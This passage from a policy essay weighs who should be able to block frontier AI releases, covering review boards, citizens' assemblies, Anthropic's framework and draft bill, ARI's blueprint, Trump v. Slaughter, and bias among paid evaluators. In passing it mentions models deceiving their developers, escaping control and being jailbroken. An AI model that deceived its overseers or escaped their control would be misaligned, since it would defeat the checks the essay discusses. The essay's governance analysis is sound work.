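The Irish recommendation went to a referendum, and politicians could hardly ignore the result. A global assembly on AI would have no global referendum, so it would be closer to the French case, in which elected leaders chose the proposals they liked.

### A review board for foundation models

In May 2022, six months before ChatGPT appeared, four Stanford researchers proposed that experts review access to powerful models. Their paper, *The Time Is Now to Develop Community Norms* (Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022), addresses "release" in the narrow sense of a developer giving outside researchers access to its models, code or data. At the time, some developers shared almost nothing, others published everything, and they had no agreed norms for choosing between the two.

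Under the proposal, a developer would announce which models were available and what research it thought most important. A researcher would apply to the board, describing the project's goals, the access it needed and a plan for handling ethical and security risks. The board would review the application and make a recommendation, and the developer would approve, reject or defer the application. Over time, the board's recommendations would establish norms that other developers could follow.

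Outside researchers, rather than the company, would thus have applied to the board, which was meant to get more access for people who had too little. The board would have had no say over product launches and could not have overruled a developer. Still, the same procedure could work for a staged release. A board could review requests from hospitals or security firms for early access to a model like Mythos Preview, whose partners Anthropic chose itself.

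No major developer is known to have adopted the plan. A month later, Stanford HAI's interview *Percy Liang on the Center for Research on Foundation Models* reported that the center was concentrating on benchmarks. The center then released HELM, a set of tests for comparing language models. In *Transparency for Foundation Models*, Liang later described a partnership with the industry consortium MLCommons to develop a standard for safety evaluations. The researchers could build benchmarks without anyone's permission, but the board needed developers to give up some control and offered them little in return.

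Case-by-case access is also vulnerable to leaks. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to researchers who applied, and within about a week somebody had posted them online for anyone to download. A review board might have chosen the recipients more carefully, but a single leak would have made its other decisions pointless.

### The bird flu papers

Biologists had already faced a similar decision. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could pass through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as humans do. H5N1 rarely infects people, but about 60% of those known to have caught it had died, according to a World Health Organization (WHO) statement reproduced by the National Academies. The teams submitted their papers to *Science* and *Nature*. Once the journals printed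 the methods, nobody would be able to recall them, as with the weights of an open model.

The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside experts, for advice. In December 2011 the panel recommended publishing the papers without key experimental details. According to Butler and Ledford's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies*, it did so because terrorists might use the details and because publication might prompt more laboratories to work on the viruses, which would make an accidental release more likely.

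On March 30, 2012, the panel reversed its position, voting unanimously to recommend full publication of Kawaoka's revised paper and 12 to 6 to recommend communicating the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's, according to KFF, a health policy organization. The NSABB (2012) said it reviewed the papers again because of a WHO meeting in February, where scientists had presented unpublished data and the two teams had clarified their findings before revising the manuscripts. Fouchier clarified that the ferrets infected through the air had not died, contrary to what many people had thought. Supporters of publication also argued that knowing the mutations would help health officials spot dangerous strains in the wild.

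Another argument against redaction was that officials had found no workable way to send the missing details to all scientists with a good reason to see them and no one else. The day before the panel's decision, the US government had also issued new rules for overseeing this kind of research, which made it easier to argue that future experiments would get attention before they reached a journal.

The experts changed their advice after getting better evidence, which can be read as a success. But they based their first recommendation on incomplete information, supplied largely by the scientists under review. Any panel judging an AI model would depend on its developer in the same way. Michael Osterholm, a panel member who voted against publishing Fouchier's paper, complained in a letter that officials had designed the March meeting to produce the result they wanted. He said the panel had heard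 too little from experts without a stake in the research.

The panel was also purely advisory, and the NSABB explained at the time that its recommendations went to the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the health secretary. The government was involved from the start because NIH had funded both studies, according to *Statement by NIH Director Francis Collins* (Collins, 2012). The officials accepted the advice in April, but the Dutch government then insisted that Fouchier needed an export license to send his paper to an American journal. He applied under protest and got one. Fourteen years later, the US government used export controls against Fable 5, which again superseded a technical argument about risk.

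Kawaoka's paper appeared in May 2012 and Fouchier's in June, around eight months after submission. Flu researchers had meanwhile agreed to a 60-day pause on this kind of experiment, but it lasted about a year. They could wait because a delay meant losing only some prestige and perhaps a grant. If an AI company waited eight months, probably nobody would want to pay for its model.

### Meta's Oversight Board

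The best precedent for a private panel that can overrule a company is the Oversight Board, which began hearing appeals about posts on Facebook and Instagram in 2020. Its members include law professors, journalists and former politicians. One member, Suzanne Nossel, draws on her experience there in *Tying Tech to the Mast* (2026) to assess what effective oversight of AI would require.

Meta, then called Facebook, committed $130 million to an irrevocable trust for the board in 2019 and another $150 million in 2022, so it could not take the money back if it disliked a ruling. But the trust would eventually run out without new contributions, which gave the board a long-term reason to stay on good terms with the company.

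The board's rulings on whether a particular post stays up are binding unless carrying them out would break the law. Its recommendations on Meta's policies are advisory, and Meta only has to respond to them publicly. In 2023, the board reviewed a video in which Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Sen, threatened his opponents with violence. It ruled that Meta had to remove the video and recommended suspending his accounts for at least six months. Meta removed the video but refused to suspend the accounts.

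In December 2025 the Oversight Board reported that Meta had acted on about 75% of the board's more than 300 recommendations and had consistently followed its rulings on posts. That is a good record for a body with no legal power, but the figures are the board's own, and the recommendations are not equally important. A company can adopt many small changes, such as telling users which rule they broke, and reject the few that would cost it a lot. Meta's record is also weak evidence about whether an AI company would accept a refusal to release its model, because a delay could cost the developer billions of dollars, while taking down a post costs Meta almost nothing.

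The board is slow compared with an AI launch. Its ordinary cases were designed to take up to 90 days from selection to decision, and its ruling on Hun Sen's January 2023 speech came at the end of June. In February 2023 the board announced an expedited process that takes between 48 hours and 30 days. It decided its first two expedited cases, on videos from the war between Israel and Hamas, in under two weeks. GPT-5.6's restricted preview lasted 13 days, so a panel could reach a decision within that time if it had staff ready and a narrow question to answer. But ruling on one video takes much less technical work than testing a new model.

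Meta also decides how much the board can see. In 2021 the board complained that the company had not been fully forthcoming about "cross-check", a system that gave politicians and celebrities extra protection from having their posts removed. The board's members had learned how large the system was from press reports based on leaked documents.

In January 2025 Meta ended its fact-checking program in the United States and loosened its rules on hate speech without first putting the changes to the board. In April the board criticized the company for announcing the changes hastily and without showing that it had studied their effects on human rights. By then the new rules had been in force for three months, and the board had no power to suspend them. An AI company could similarly follow a panel's rulings on individual models while rewriting the safety framework on which those rulings depend.

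Two other members of the board, Kenji Yoshino and Ronaldo Lemos, still think AI companies should learn from it. In *What AI Companies Can Learn From the Oversight Board* (Tech Policy Press), they urge companies to create independent bodies that decide specific cases and publish their reasons. They contrast such bodies with Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose governing agreement is not public and whose trustees serve one-year terms. According to a summary of Yoshino's interview in *Scaling Laws* (Frazier, Klonick and Yoshino, 2026), overseers should also be representative and apply external standards. External standards would partly solve the problem of 2025, because the company could not rewrite them.

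An AI version of Meta's Oversight Board would also have to hear cases before launch, with the release on hold until it ruled. The Oversight Board reviews most posts after Meta has decided what to do with them, and a mistake about one post is usually easy to correct. For open-weight models, a ruling after release would be useless because downloaded copies can't be recalled.

### Speed, knowledge and mandate

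DemocracyNext, an organization that promotes citizens' assemblies, counts more than 1,000 such processes worldwide but describes them as "resource-intensive, slow, and hard to scale". One of the few on AI took place in Snohomish County, Washington, where 40 randomly selected residents met over three weekends to consider how local government should use the technology. Together they spent more than 1,000 hours on the process and approved 35 of more than 50 proposed recommendations, according to New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI*. Three weekends would fit inside a 30-day review, but recruiting the members and preparing the evidence usually take months.

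An assembly could do this work before any particular model is ready. It could meet once a year to revise the limits, and testers could apply them within days. But models now gain unexpected abilities between one year and the next, so testers would need instructions for a danger the assembly hadn't considered, perhaps to hold the model back until a smaller standing group of members could meet.

The bird flu case suggests that critics are only partly right to doubt that randomly chosen people can understand frontier models. Eighteen specialists studied the same revised paper by Fouchier, and six voted against the majority. They probably disagreed less about virology than about how much risk to accept for the sake of useful research, which expertise in virology doesn't settle. A jury of citizens could reasonably make that judgment once experts had explained the facts. Secrecy is a harder problem,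 because no government would show 200 people drawn from around the world exactly how a model helps someone attack a power grid. The assembly's members would have to trust a summary.

The objection about mandate applies to both scientists and citizens, because nobody elected either group. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* argues that research on AI and democracy pays too much attention to temporary "mini-publics" and too little to the lasting groups through which people act together. An assembly's members go home when it ends, but a party, union or campaign group can keep pressing a government or company to keep its promises.

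Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, replies that nobody elected Sam Altman either. Austin cites a poll for *The Wall Street Journal* in which 57% of Americans favored immediate federal regulation of AI and 63% favored a pause in AI development and data center construction until safeguards were in place. These figures suggest that executives are taking risks most people would rather avoid. They don't show that the public would accept a particular assembly's decision, especially a decision to release a model that most people feared.

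The companies have run large public consultations. Meta brought together nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries in 2022 to discuss bullying in virtual reality, and Anthropic trained an experimental model on principles drawn from about 1,000 Americans in 2023. But DemocracyNext's *Public deliberation can’t be an afterthought in AI governance* points out that the labs set the agenda and the results do not bind them. None of these consultations let the public decide whether a model should be released.

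Landemore therefore asks governments and the United Nations to give the assemblies official standing, public money and a commitment to act on the results. With all three, an assembly would have a much better claim to a mandate. But it would also depend on governments that are competing to develop AI, any of which could withdraw support after a decision it disliked.

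## The view that only a government can hold the veto

Some people think a private standards body or verifier would depend on the state as much as a citizens' assembly would, so the state should make the decision itself. They would let private organizations test models and publish the results, but only a government could stop a release.

### The case for the state

A frontier model creates risks for people who have no dealings with its developer. For example, an attacker could use one to shut down a hospital's computers, endangering patients who never agreed to the developer's terms and had no say over the launch. Somebody has to decide how much of this risk strangers must bear in return for the model's benefits. In a democracy, voters can remove the politicians who make such decisions, but not the board of a standards body.

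Some of the evidence is also secret. Whether a model would help someone build a biological weapon depends partly on which steps past weapons programs failed at, and governments classify much of what they know about that. If a model finds a software flaw, it may matter whether a hostile state already knows about it. A government can give private testers security clearances, but officials would still choose what to show them and could influence the verdict that way.

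Finally, a state can compel compliance. It can demand records, order a cloud provider to shut a model down and imprison people who defy the order. A private body can do these things only as far as a law or contract allows.

These arguments do not all lead to a government veto. The one about mandate comes closest, but a legislature could largely satisfy it by setting the limits in law and leaving a private body to apply them. Secrecy matters less when examiners are testing whether a model deceives its developer, because they mainly need access to the model. Because the state holds the power to compel, it must enforce a refusal, but another body could still make the decision, just as courts regularly enforce the awards of private arbitrators without rehearing the case.

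### Anthropic's framework

In June 2026 Anthropic asked governments to take this power over companies like itself. Dario Amodei wrote in an essay that month that "the government should have the power to block or deter deployment" of models that outside assessors found to present unacceptable risks, Lawfare reported. He modeled his proposal on aviation safety, according to a summary from Fudan University. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* noted that two days after the essay, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign access to Fable 5.

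Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026) would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold, and that either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Developers would test for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. They would publish a risk report at least every six months, and an independent evaluator would see the unredacted version and publish a review.

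A government agency would then look for any of four violations:

- The developer has not completed and published the required reports or evaluations.
- The evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest.
- The evaluator did not get enough time or access.
- The developer's risk assessment or the evaluator found that its models, as deployed, pose a significant risk of catastrophe even with their safeguards.

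For any of these, the agency could seek fines or a ban on deploying further models until the developer had fixed the problem. In extreme cases, it could have the developer restrict models already in use.

The comparison with aviation holds only in part. The Federal Aviation Administration certifies an aircraft design before it can carry passengers, and it can ground the aircraft later. Anthropic's agency could do something like grounding, but no launch would need a certificate. Since the finding of risk concerns models "as deployed", the agency would often act only after the first dangerous release, which would be too late for an open-weight model.

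Anthropic also offers lawmakers a choice of safeguards against misuse of this power. One would stop the agency from acting on its own assessment of the risk. Suppose government scientists concluded that a model could help someone make a dangerous virus, but the developer and its evaluator disagreed. The agency could not use its veto unless it could show one of the other violations, such as giving the evaluator too little time. The government would hold the veto, but a private evaluator would largely decide when it could be used. It would therefore matter a lot who chose the evaluator. Anthropic suggests that agencies could rate evaluators and assign highly rated ones at random in high-stakes cases. It would also like a government team to be able to do the evaluations eventually.

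### The draft bill that leaked

Anthropic then turned these ideas into a draft bill and showed it privately to lawmakers. Politico published the draft on October 16. A company spokesperson said the draft represented the framework's proposals, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). However, the draft would give the government much less power than the framework would.

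Under the draft bill, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The framework had required a "significant" risk, which did not have to be imminent. A model that might well enable an attack next year could therefore meet the framework's test but not the bill's.

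The Commerce Department could not issue the order itself. Hashim (2026) explains in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the department would have to petition a federal court and make its own detailed case, separate from anything an evaluator had found. The court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, so a judge with no technical training might have to rule on whether a jailbreak was dangerous. The judge would also have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, pointed out that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

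Evaluators would register with Commerce but could certify themselves, and developers could pay them as long as the fee did not depend on the result. In June, Anthropic had recommended setting standards for evaluators and exploring a licensing system, and had said that Congress should not override state laws without a rigorous federal regime. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* asked for more power to block models than the bills then before Congress would give. The October draft would give the government less power than the FRONTIER Act would, and would stop state legislatures and courts from suspending models on grounds of catastrophic risk.

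Hashim says the draft has good rules on company security, but reads it as the work of a company protecting itself from "a capricious executive branch". That is plausible, because Anthropic had lost its best model for 18 days in June without seeing detailed evidence. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs said the language on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it.

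### ARI's blueprint

The most complete plan for keeping the decision in government is ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, published in August. Like the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act, ARI separates checking whether a developer follows its safety framework from judging whether the framework is good enough. It would eventually let licensed private verifiers do the checking but would never delegate the judgment, because that judgment determines how much risk the public has to accept.

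The government would set minimum standards for every framework, and the safety margin could rise but not fall. Developers would contribute expertise but would not write the rules. The standards would cover internal use as well as public release, and each framework would have to state in advance the conditions for stopping development or deployment. If the developer and the government disagreed over whether a safeguard was adequate, the developer would have to halt further work or deployment until they settled the dispute. The FRONTIER Act, by contrast, would normally leave the model in use during such a dispute.

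Private verifiers would come in gradually, one type of risk at a time. For cyberattacks, for example, only government examiners would check at first whether a developer followed its cyber rules. Once officials had certified that enough good verifiers existed, the developer would also hire one of its own choice, so that two teams examined the same safeguards. In the last phase, two private verifiers would do the work, one chosen by the developer and one assigned by the government. The government would still conduct some examinations of every type to check the verifiers' work. If no good market for verifiers developed, the plan would stay in its first phase.

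ARI expects the government to run short of examiners before it runs short of expertise. That seems optimistic, because CAISI's $15 million a year would pay about 15 engineers at the $1 million salary that Thomas considers the going rate. ARI proposes dedicated funding and special authority over hiring and pay, perhaps through a national laboratory, but Congress would have to provide them.

In an emergency, senior officials could stop a model at once. Their order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. The order would then stay in force while the court considered the request, but only for a fixed period. To grant the extension, the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm.

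### Two supporters of a new agency

Cass Sunstein, a Harvard law professor who ran the White House's regulatory review office under President Obama, wants a five-member AI Regulatory Commission. It could investigate companies, write rules, impose fines and issue emergency orders. Sunstein (2026), in *The AI Regulatory Commission*, would allow those orders against "imminent or catastrophic threats", so the commission could act on a catastrophic danger even if it wasn't imminent. He calls his notes tentative, however, and isn't sure whether the commission should license AI or whether the companies should fund it.

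Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the Federal Communications Commission, opposes industry self-regulation. *With AI we need both competition and safety*, which he co-wrote for Brookings in 2024, argues that without uniform, enforceable standards, companies that cut corners gain an advantage and push the others to do the same. This is a problem for any voluntary scheme, including the Standards Authority, because the most careful member gives up the most by belonging. The October article *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (Wheeler, 2026) objects that the White House accord lets companies define the scope of their own oversight.

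In *Former FCC Chair Tom Wheeler on AI Regulation*, Frazier, Rozenshtein and colleagues (2024) report that Wheeler thinks a new agency is probably necessary because existing ones lack the right culture, structure and staff. He opposes self-regulation, but that does not mean he supports release vetoes. In *Licensing AI is not the answer*, Wheeler (2024) called a licensing agency impractical and anticompetitive, and wanted a regulator that would enforce standards for how companies develop and operate AI.

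### How they would use the power

These proposals mostly give a government the power to intervene, and none clearly requires it to approve every launch. They differ over how much the government must prove and when a judge gets involved.

| Proposal | Who would stop a model | What they would have to show | Role of the courts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's framework | An agency, or a court at its request | One of four violations, including a finding of significant catastrophic risk | Fast review, or approval before any remedy, as lawmakers choose |
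| Anthropic's draft bill | A federal court, at Commerce's request | An imminent risk above the bill's threshold | Decide the whole question afresh |
| ARI's blueprint | The regulator or, in emergencies, named senior officials | Failure to meet federal standards, or present or imminent severe harm | Rule on any extension of an emergency order beyond 72 hours |
| Sunstein's commission | Five commissioners | An imminent or catastrophic threat, for emergency orders | "Probably" review emergency orders |

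The dispute over Fable 5 would have gone very differently under each of the first three proposals. Under Anthropic's framework, with the limit on the agency's own judgment in place, the Amazon researchers' report would not have been enough, because Amazon was neither the developer nor its evaluator. Under the draft bill, Commerce would have had to persuade a judge before Anthropic withdrew anything, and verbal evidence of one jailbreak would almost certainly have failed. Under ARI's plan, the model could have gone offline on June 12, but the government would have had to go to court by June 15 to keep it offline.

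ARI's timetable suits a danger that could spread within days. It lets officials act before they have a complete case but requires them to produce one quickly. By contrast, an emergency order under the FRONTIER Act could last 45 days before a judge looked at the evidence. ARI does not specify how long an extended order could last without a ruling, which could matter to a developer as much as the 72 hours.

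### What *Trump v. Slaughter* changed

The usual way to keep politics out of such decisions was to give them to an independent commission, whose members the president could remove only for good reason, such as neglect of duty. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court made this approach very difficult. In March 2025 President Trump had fired the two Democrats on the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), telling them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. One of them, Rebecca Slaughter, sued. The Court ruled against her 6–3 and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 precedent that had protected FTC commissioners.

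In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, so anyone who uses it must answer to the president. He identified three such powers at the Federal Trade Commission, which writes binding rules, decides cases against companies and sues them on the government's behalf. An agency that could stop the release of an AI model would need at least one of these powers.

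The decision covers only FTC commissioners, so Gadinis slightly overstates it when he writes that the president now controls every agency except the Federal Reserve. But the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that members of dozens of similar commissions probably now serve at the president's pleasure. The dissenting justices named the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the energy commission that supervises NERC as examples, according to DLA Piper (2026). Sunstein cites the nuclear commission as an example of an independent agency, and he admits that Congress probably cannot create an AI commission of that kind. His best substitute is an unenforceable public promise by the president not to fire the AI commission's members without cause.

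In a companion case, the Court let a Federal Reserve governor's protection stand, citing the Reserve's distinct history. A new AI agency would have no such history. The Court also left several questions open, including whether Congress can protect lower-ranking officials, which could matter for the scientists who run the tests.

Elsewhere in the opinion, Roberts distinguished the power to take companies to court from powers of "an investigative and informative nature", which may only assist Congress. He did not rule that Congress could protect the members of a body with only those powers from being fired. Still, a public testing agency that examined models and reported its findings would have a better claim to independence than one that could block their release. Congress might therefore be able to protect the testers while leaving the final decision with officials the president can fire.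 The public could still read the testers' warnings if those officials ignored them.

The ruling didn't cause what happened in June. The Commerce Department issued its directive 17 days before the decision, and presidents could always fire the commerce secretary. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) criticized "recurring flip-flopping" as the department imposed the restrictions and then lifted them in stages. *Slaughter* did remove one of the obvious remedies. Future policy may also become less stable. National Law Review expects agencies to change more with each election, so a developer might spend two years meeting one administration's standard only to face a different one under the next.

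Congress still has some ways to limit a president's influence. The Congressional Research Service mentions detailed procedures, Senate confirmation, a minimum number of members for a decision, and supermajority votes. For example, if the president's party held three of the five seats on an AI commission that needed four votes to block a model, it could not act alone against a company it disliked. But if the president fired the two opposition members, the remaining three could not block any model. If the commission instead needed four votes to approve a model, the same firings would prevent any release.

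Courts are a stronger protection, because the president cannot fire federal judges. This is the best argument for the procedure in Anthropic's draft bill, though it might be slow. But judges can only rule on cases that reach them. Commerce would have to prove its case to punish a company, but it could protect a favored company by not filing one, and courts seldom review a decision not to act. Requiring a judge's approval therefore protects developers from a political veto much better than it protects the public from a political decision to ignore a dangerous model.

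Roberts regarded presidential control as a form of accountability, since voters know "whom to blame—and whom to fire". Supporters of a government veto can hardly dismiss this, because they also appeal to elections to justify state control. But if the public's mandate comes through the president, a president who uses release decisions to reward friends can claim that mandate too. Voters could punish the abuse only at the next election, and few would base their vote on one delayed model. Many supporters of a private decision-maker begin their argument with this weakness. But under the private nondelegation doctrine, the government would have to supervise a private body that exercised government power, and the president could probably fire the officials who supervised it.

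### An international body

A body set up by many governments would avoid part of this problem, since no president could dismiss its staff. On September 22, leaders and ministers of 21 countries joined the European Commission in calling for compulsory testing of frontier models before release, with outside experts given enough access to judge the risks. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, reports that they also asked UN members to consider a new international body. It would set standards, check compliance and bring states together when AI capabilities crossed agreed thresholds, but its listed functions do not include blocking a release.

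Two months later, on November 23, 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres went further by setting a timeline. According to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026), he called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, within a year. A year is very little time to negotiate a treaty, but newer models usually overtake a frontier model sooner than that.

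The signatories in September included Germany, Canada, Australia and Singapore. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign. Most of the leading developers are American and their closest rivals are Chinese, so most of the countries asking for oversight could not impose it on a leading developer at home.

Distance from the developers would help the body be neutral between companies. Norway has no obvious reason to prefer OpenAI to Anthropic, and neither company has a contract dispute with Singapore's defense ministry. An international panel that applied the same test to every developer would have been much harder to suspect of a grudge in June than the Trump administration was.

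An independent body would not be neutral between states, because release decisions affect their relative power. Delaying an American model would help China catch up, and countries without frontier developers might gain from slowing both. Each government would also want early access to the test results for its own defense. Officials in Washington would be reluctant to give foreign inspectors a model that could attack American systems, and might reasonably suspect some of the inspectors of working for rival intelligence services. If the body let each country test its own companies' models to avoid this problem, it would be relying on the governments it was supposed to check.

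The International Atomic Energy Agency faces a similar limit. Its inspectors check whether countries are diverting nuclear material to weapons, but its strongest response to a breach is to report it to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China can each veto action. An AI body that relied on the Council could not enforce a refusal against either country, and most frontier models come from those two. Either government could also leave the body, as the United States left the World Health Organization in January 2026.

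The 21 countries and the EU could refuse, without American or Chinese consent, to let a model into their markets until it had passed a common test. A developer might well accept a short delay to be able to sell across the whole EU. But it could still release the model at home in the meantime, and attackers there could use it against computers anywhere.

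## Whether a body paid by the companies it judges can be neutral

Governments have their own interests in release decisions, which is one reason to want a private body. But most of the private bodies proposed so far would depend on developers' money. Developers would pay an IVO directly, the Standards Authority's founders would presumably fund it, and even Thomas's levy on computing power would fall partly on Google. A company could try to buy a favorable verdict. Verdicts can also favor the client without any dishonesty, and this is harder to prevent because the people judging sincerely think they are being fair.

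### How bias arises without corruption

An evaluator that hopes for another contract next year has a reason to settle doubtful points in the client's favor, and tests of frontier models produce many doubtful points, such as whether a jailbreak that works once in fifty attempts is serious. *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits*, a 2002 article by Max Bazerman, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, described an experiment in which 139 professional auditors judged ambiguous accounts. Some imagined that the company had hired them, and others imagined that a different firm had. The first group was about 30% more likely to approve the accounting, even though nobody stood to gain.

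A developer's freedom to choose its evaluator can distort results even if every evaluator is fair. For example, if attackers get past a model's safeguards 5% of the time, five honest evaluators using different methods might estimate the rate at 2%, 4%, 5%, 6% and 8%, which average to the true rate. But a developer that knows whose methods produce the lowest estimates can hire that evaluator and truthfully report an independent finding of 2%. The evaluator whose methods produce the highest estimates gets less work and may eventually close.

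When staff move between the body and the companies it judges, their loyalties and ambitions can bias its decisions. A tester who hopes to work at OpenAI may hesitate to embarrass it, and a former OpenAI engineer may trust old colleagues too readily or hold a grudge against them.

Even an AI evaluator that takes no money from developers is under pressure to keep its access to their models. Listed companies must by law open their books to auditors, but AI developers mostly give evaluators access voluntarily. Brundage and colleagues warn that evaluators may avoid certain findings or disclosures because they want to see the next model.

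An evaluator and a developer may share beliefs about what is dangerous. If both are sure that a certain kind of failure won't happen, neither will test for it.

### The pollution experiment in Gujarat

The best evidence on how payment affects auditors comes from factories in Gujarat, a state in western India. Since 1996 the state had required its more polluting plants to hire outside auditors, who measured emissions three times a year and reported to the state's pollution control board. The system had sensible safeguards on paper. The board recertified audit teams every two years, no audit firm could work for the same plant more than three years in a row, and a firm that filed false reports could lose its certificate. But each plant chose and paid its own auditor, and the going price was often too low to cover the cost of the measurements.

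Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the board's help. Their sample was all 473 eligible plants, most of them textile factories, in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly put 233 plants under new rules for 2009 and 2010 and left the other 240 under the old ones. The new rules made four changes:

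- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that one.
- A central pool paid auditors a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, then about $900. Plants under the old rules reported paying an average of about 24,000.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings. The researchers call these visits back-checks.
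- In the second year, auditors earned more for accuracy, as measured by the back-checks. The most accurate half got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the engineers also made surprise visits to some plants under the old rules. They found that 56% of readings there met the legal limits, whereas the auditors had reported about 85%, so 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance. For particulates, a form of air pollution, 73% of the auditors' readings fell just under the limit, compared with 19% of the engineers'. The auditors seemed to be writing down numbers that would pass without attracting attention.

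The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, to roughly one reading in twenty. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time and reported higher pollution at the plants where the new rules applied, so better auditors do not explain the improvement.

Plants under the new rules also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than the comparison group's, a drop that J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* puts at 28%. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of this difference, and capping the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. Most of the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, while the share of readings within the limits hardly changed. The board usually reserved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off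 a plant's electricity, for the worst violations, so plants responded to honest reports mainly when they risked serious punishment.

The researchers introduced the changes together, so they could not tell how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the bonuses began, which suggests that the bonuses helped. Auditors under the old rules were also more accurate when engineers had recently checked their work.

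The board adopted random assignment and fixed fees across the state in 2015. But 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019) found that the board still had not introduced on-site back-checks. 3ie, which funded the experiment, could not get an official explanation but suggested that the cause might be a lack of resources or the influence of existing auditors. Without back-checks, the board cannot easily tell whether auditors are still honest.

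### A market with a handful of developers

AI evaluators probably file false results far less often than Gujarat's auditors did. Many of those auditors apparently skipped the measurements, while organizations such as METR publish their methods and depend on their reputation among researchers. But the same auditing firms reported differently when someone other than the companies they audited chose and paid them, and that finding applies more widely.

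King's main answer to the worry about lenient IVOs is that they would lose their licenses. Gujarat's original safeguards included the same threat to auditors, but the board rarely had the evidence to act on it. The FRONTIER Act would let officials repeat an IVO's tests, and the Gujarat experiment is a good reason to require them to do so regularly and without warning.

Random assignment would be much less effective in AI. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the experiment's first year, most of them able to do the same job. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people worldwide work full-time on evaluating the safety of frontier AI, and their organizations specialize. SecureBio assesses biological risks, for example, while Apollo Research concentrates on deception. If only two organizations can do a particular test well, a developer has an even chance of getting the one it prefers.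 It will also work with both of them again soon, so each still has a reason to stay on good terms with it.

Evaluators also need time to learn how a developer operates, so randomly reassigning them every year would waste much of their effort. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in complicated settings such as financial auditing.

Back-checks could work better in some ways for AI than for factories, because a developer can preserve a version of a model so that a second team tests exactly the same thing, while smoke and wastewater change from day to day. Disagreements would be harder to interpret, though. Gujarat's auditors and engineers used the same equipment and standard procedures, whereas one AI team may break a model's safeguards because it tried for longer. If evaluators earned bonuses for matching the second team, they might all choose the same familiar tests. Rewarding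 them for serious flaws that the second team could reproduce would be better, but somebody would then have to make sure they didn't neglect evidence that a model was safe.

### Credit ratings before 2008

A market with few evaluators could in theory make them more careful, because each has a valuable reputation to protect. Credit ratings are a discouraging precedent. Rating agencies grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay. Investors originally paid for the grades, but in the 1970s the agencies began charging the companies and banks selling the bonds. By the 2000s three agencies, Standard & Poor's, Moody's and Fitch, dominated the business, and all three or their predecessors had been rating bonds since before the Second World War.

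Banks packaged home loans into securities that they could sell only if an agency rated them highly. A bank could ask several agencies what grade they expected to give and then hire the most generous one. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which investigated the crash for Congress, found that 83% of the mortgage securities Moody's rated triple-A in 2006 were later downgraded.

Bad forecasting accounts for some of those failures, since many people with no client to please also failed to foresee the fall in house prices. But Duflo and colleagues cite two studies as evidence that payment also contributed. One compared two teams inside the same agency and found that the team monitoring existing ratings was more accurate than the team closer to the business side. The other compared an agency paid by issuers with one paid by investors. Their ratings of the same companies differed more when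 the issuer-paid agency had more business at stake.

The reforms left most of this arrangement in place, and issuers still choose and pay for most ratings. In 2008 New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, got the agencies to agree to upfront payment, which made their income less dependent on giving a grade the client liked. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 restricted the other services they could sell to clients. The Senate had voted for a board that would assign agencies to new securities of this kind, but the final law ordered a study instead, and the SEC never set up such a system.

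### Financial audits after Enron

Congress went further with accountants. Before 2002, accounting firms reviewed one another's work. Deloitte gave a clean review to Arthur Andersen, the auditor of the energy company Enron, as Enron was collapsing in an accounting scandal. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect auditors and punish bad work. It also restricted the consulting that auditors could sell to their clients, required the partner leading an audit to change every five years, and put independent directors in charge of hiring the auditor. However, the client still pays the auditor and can keep the same firm for decades.

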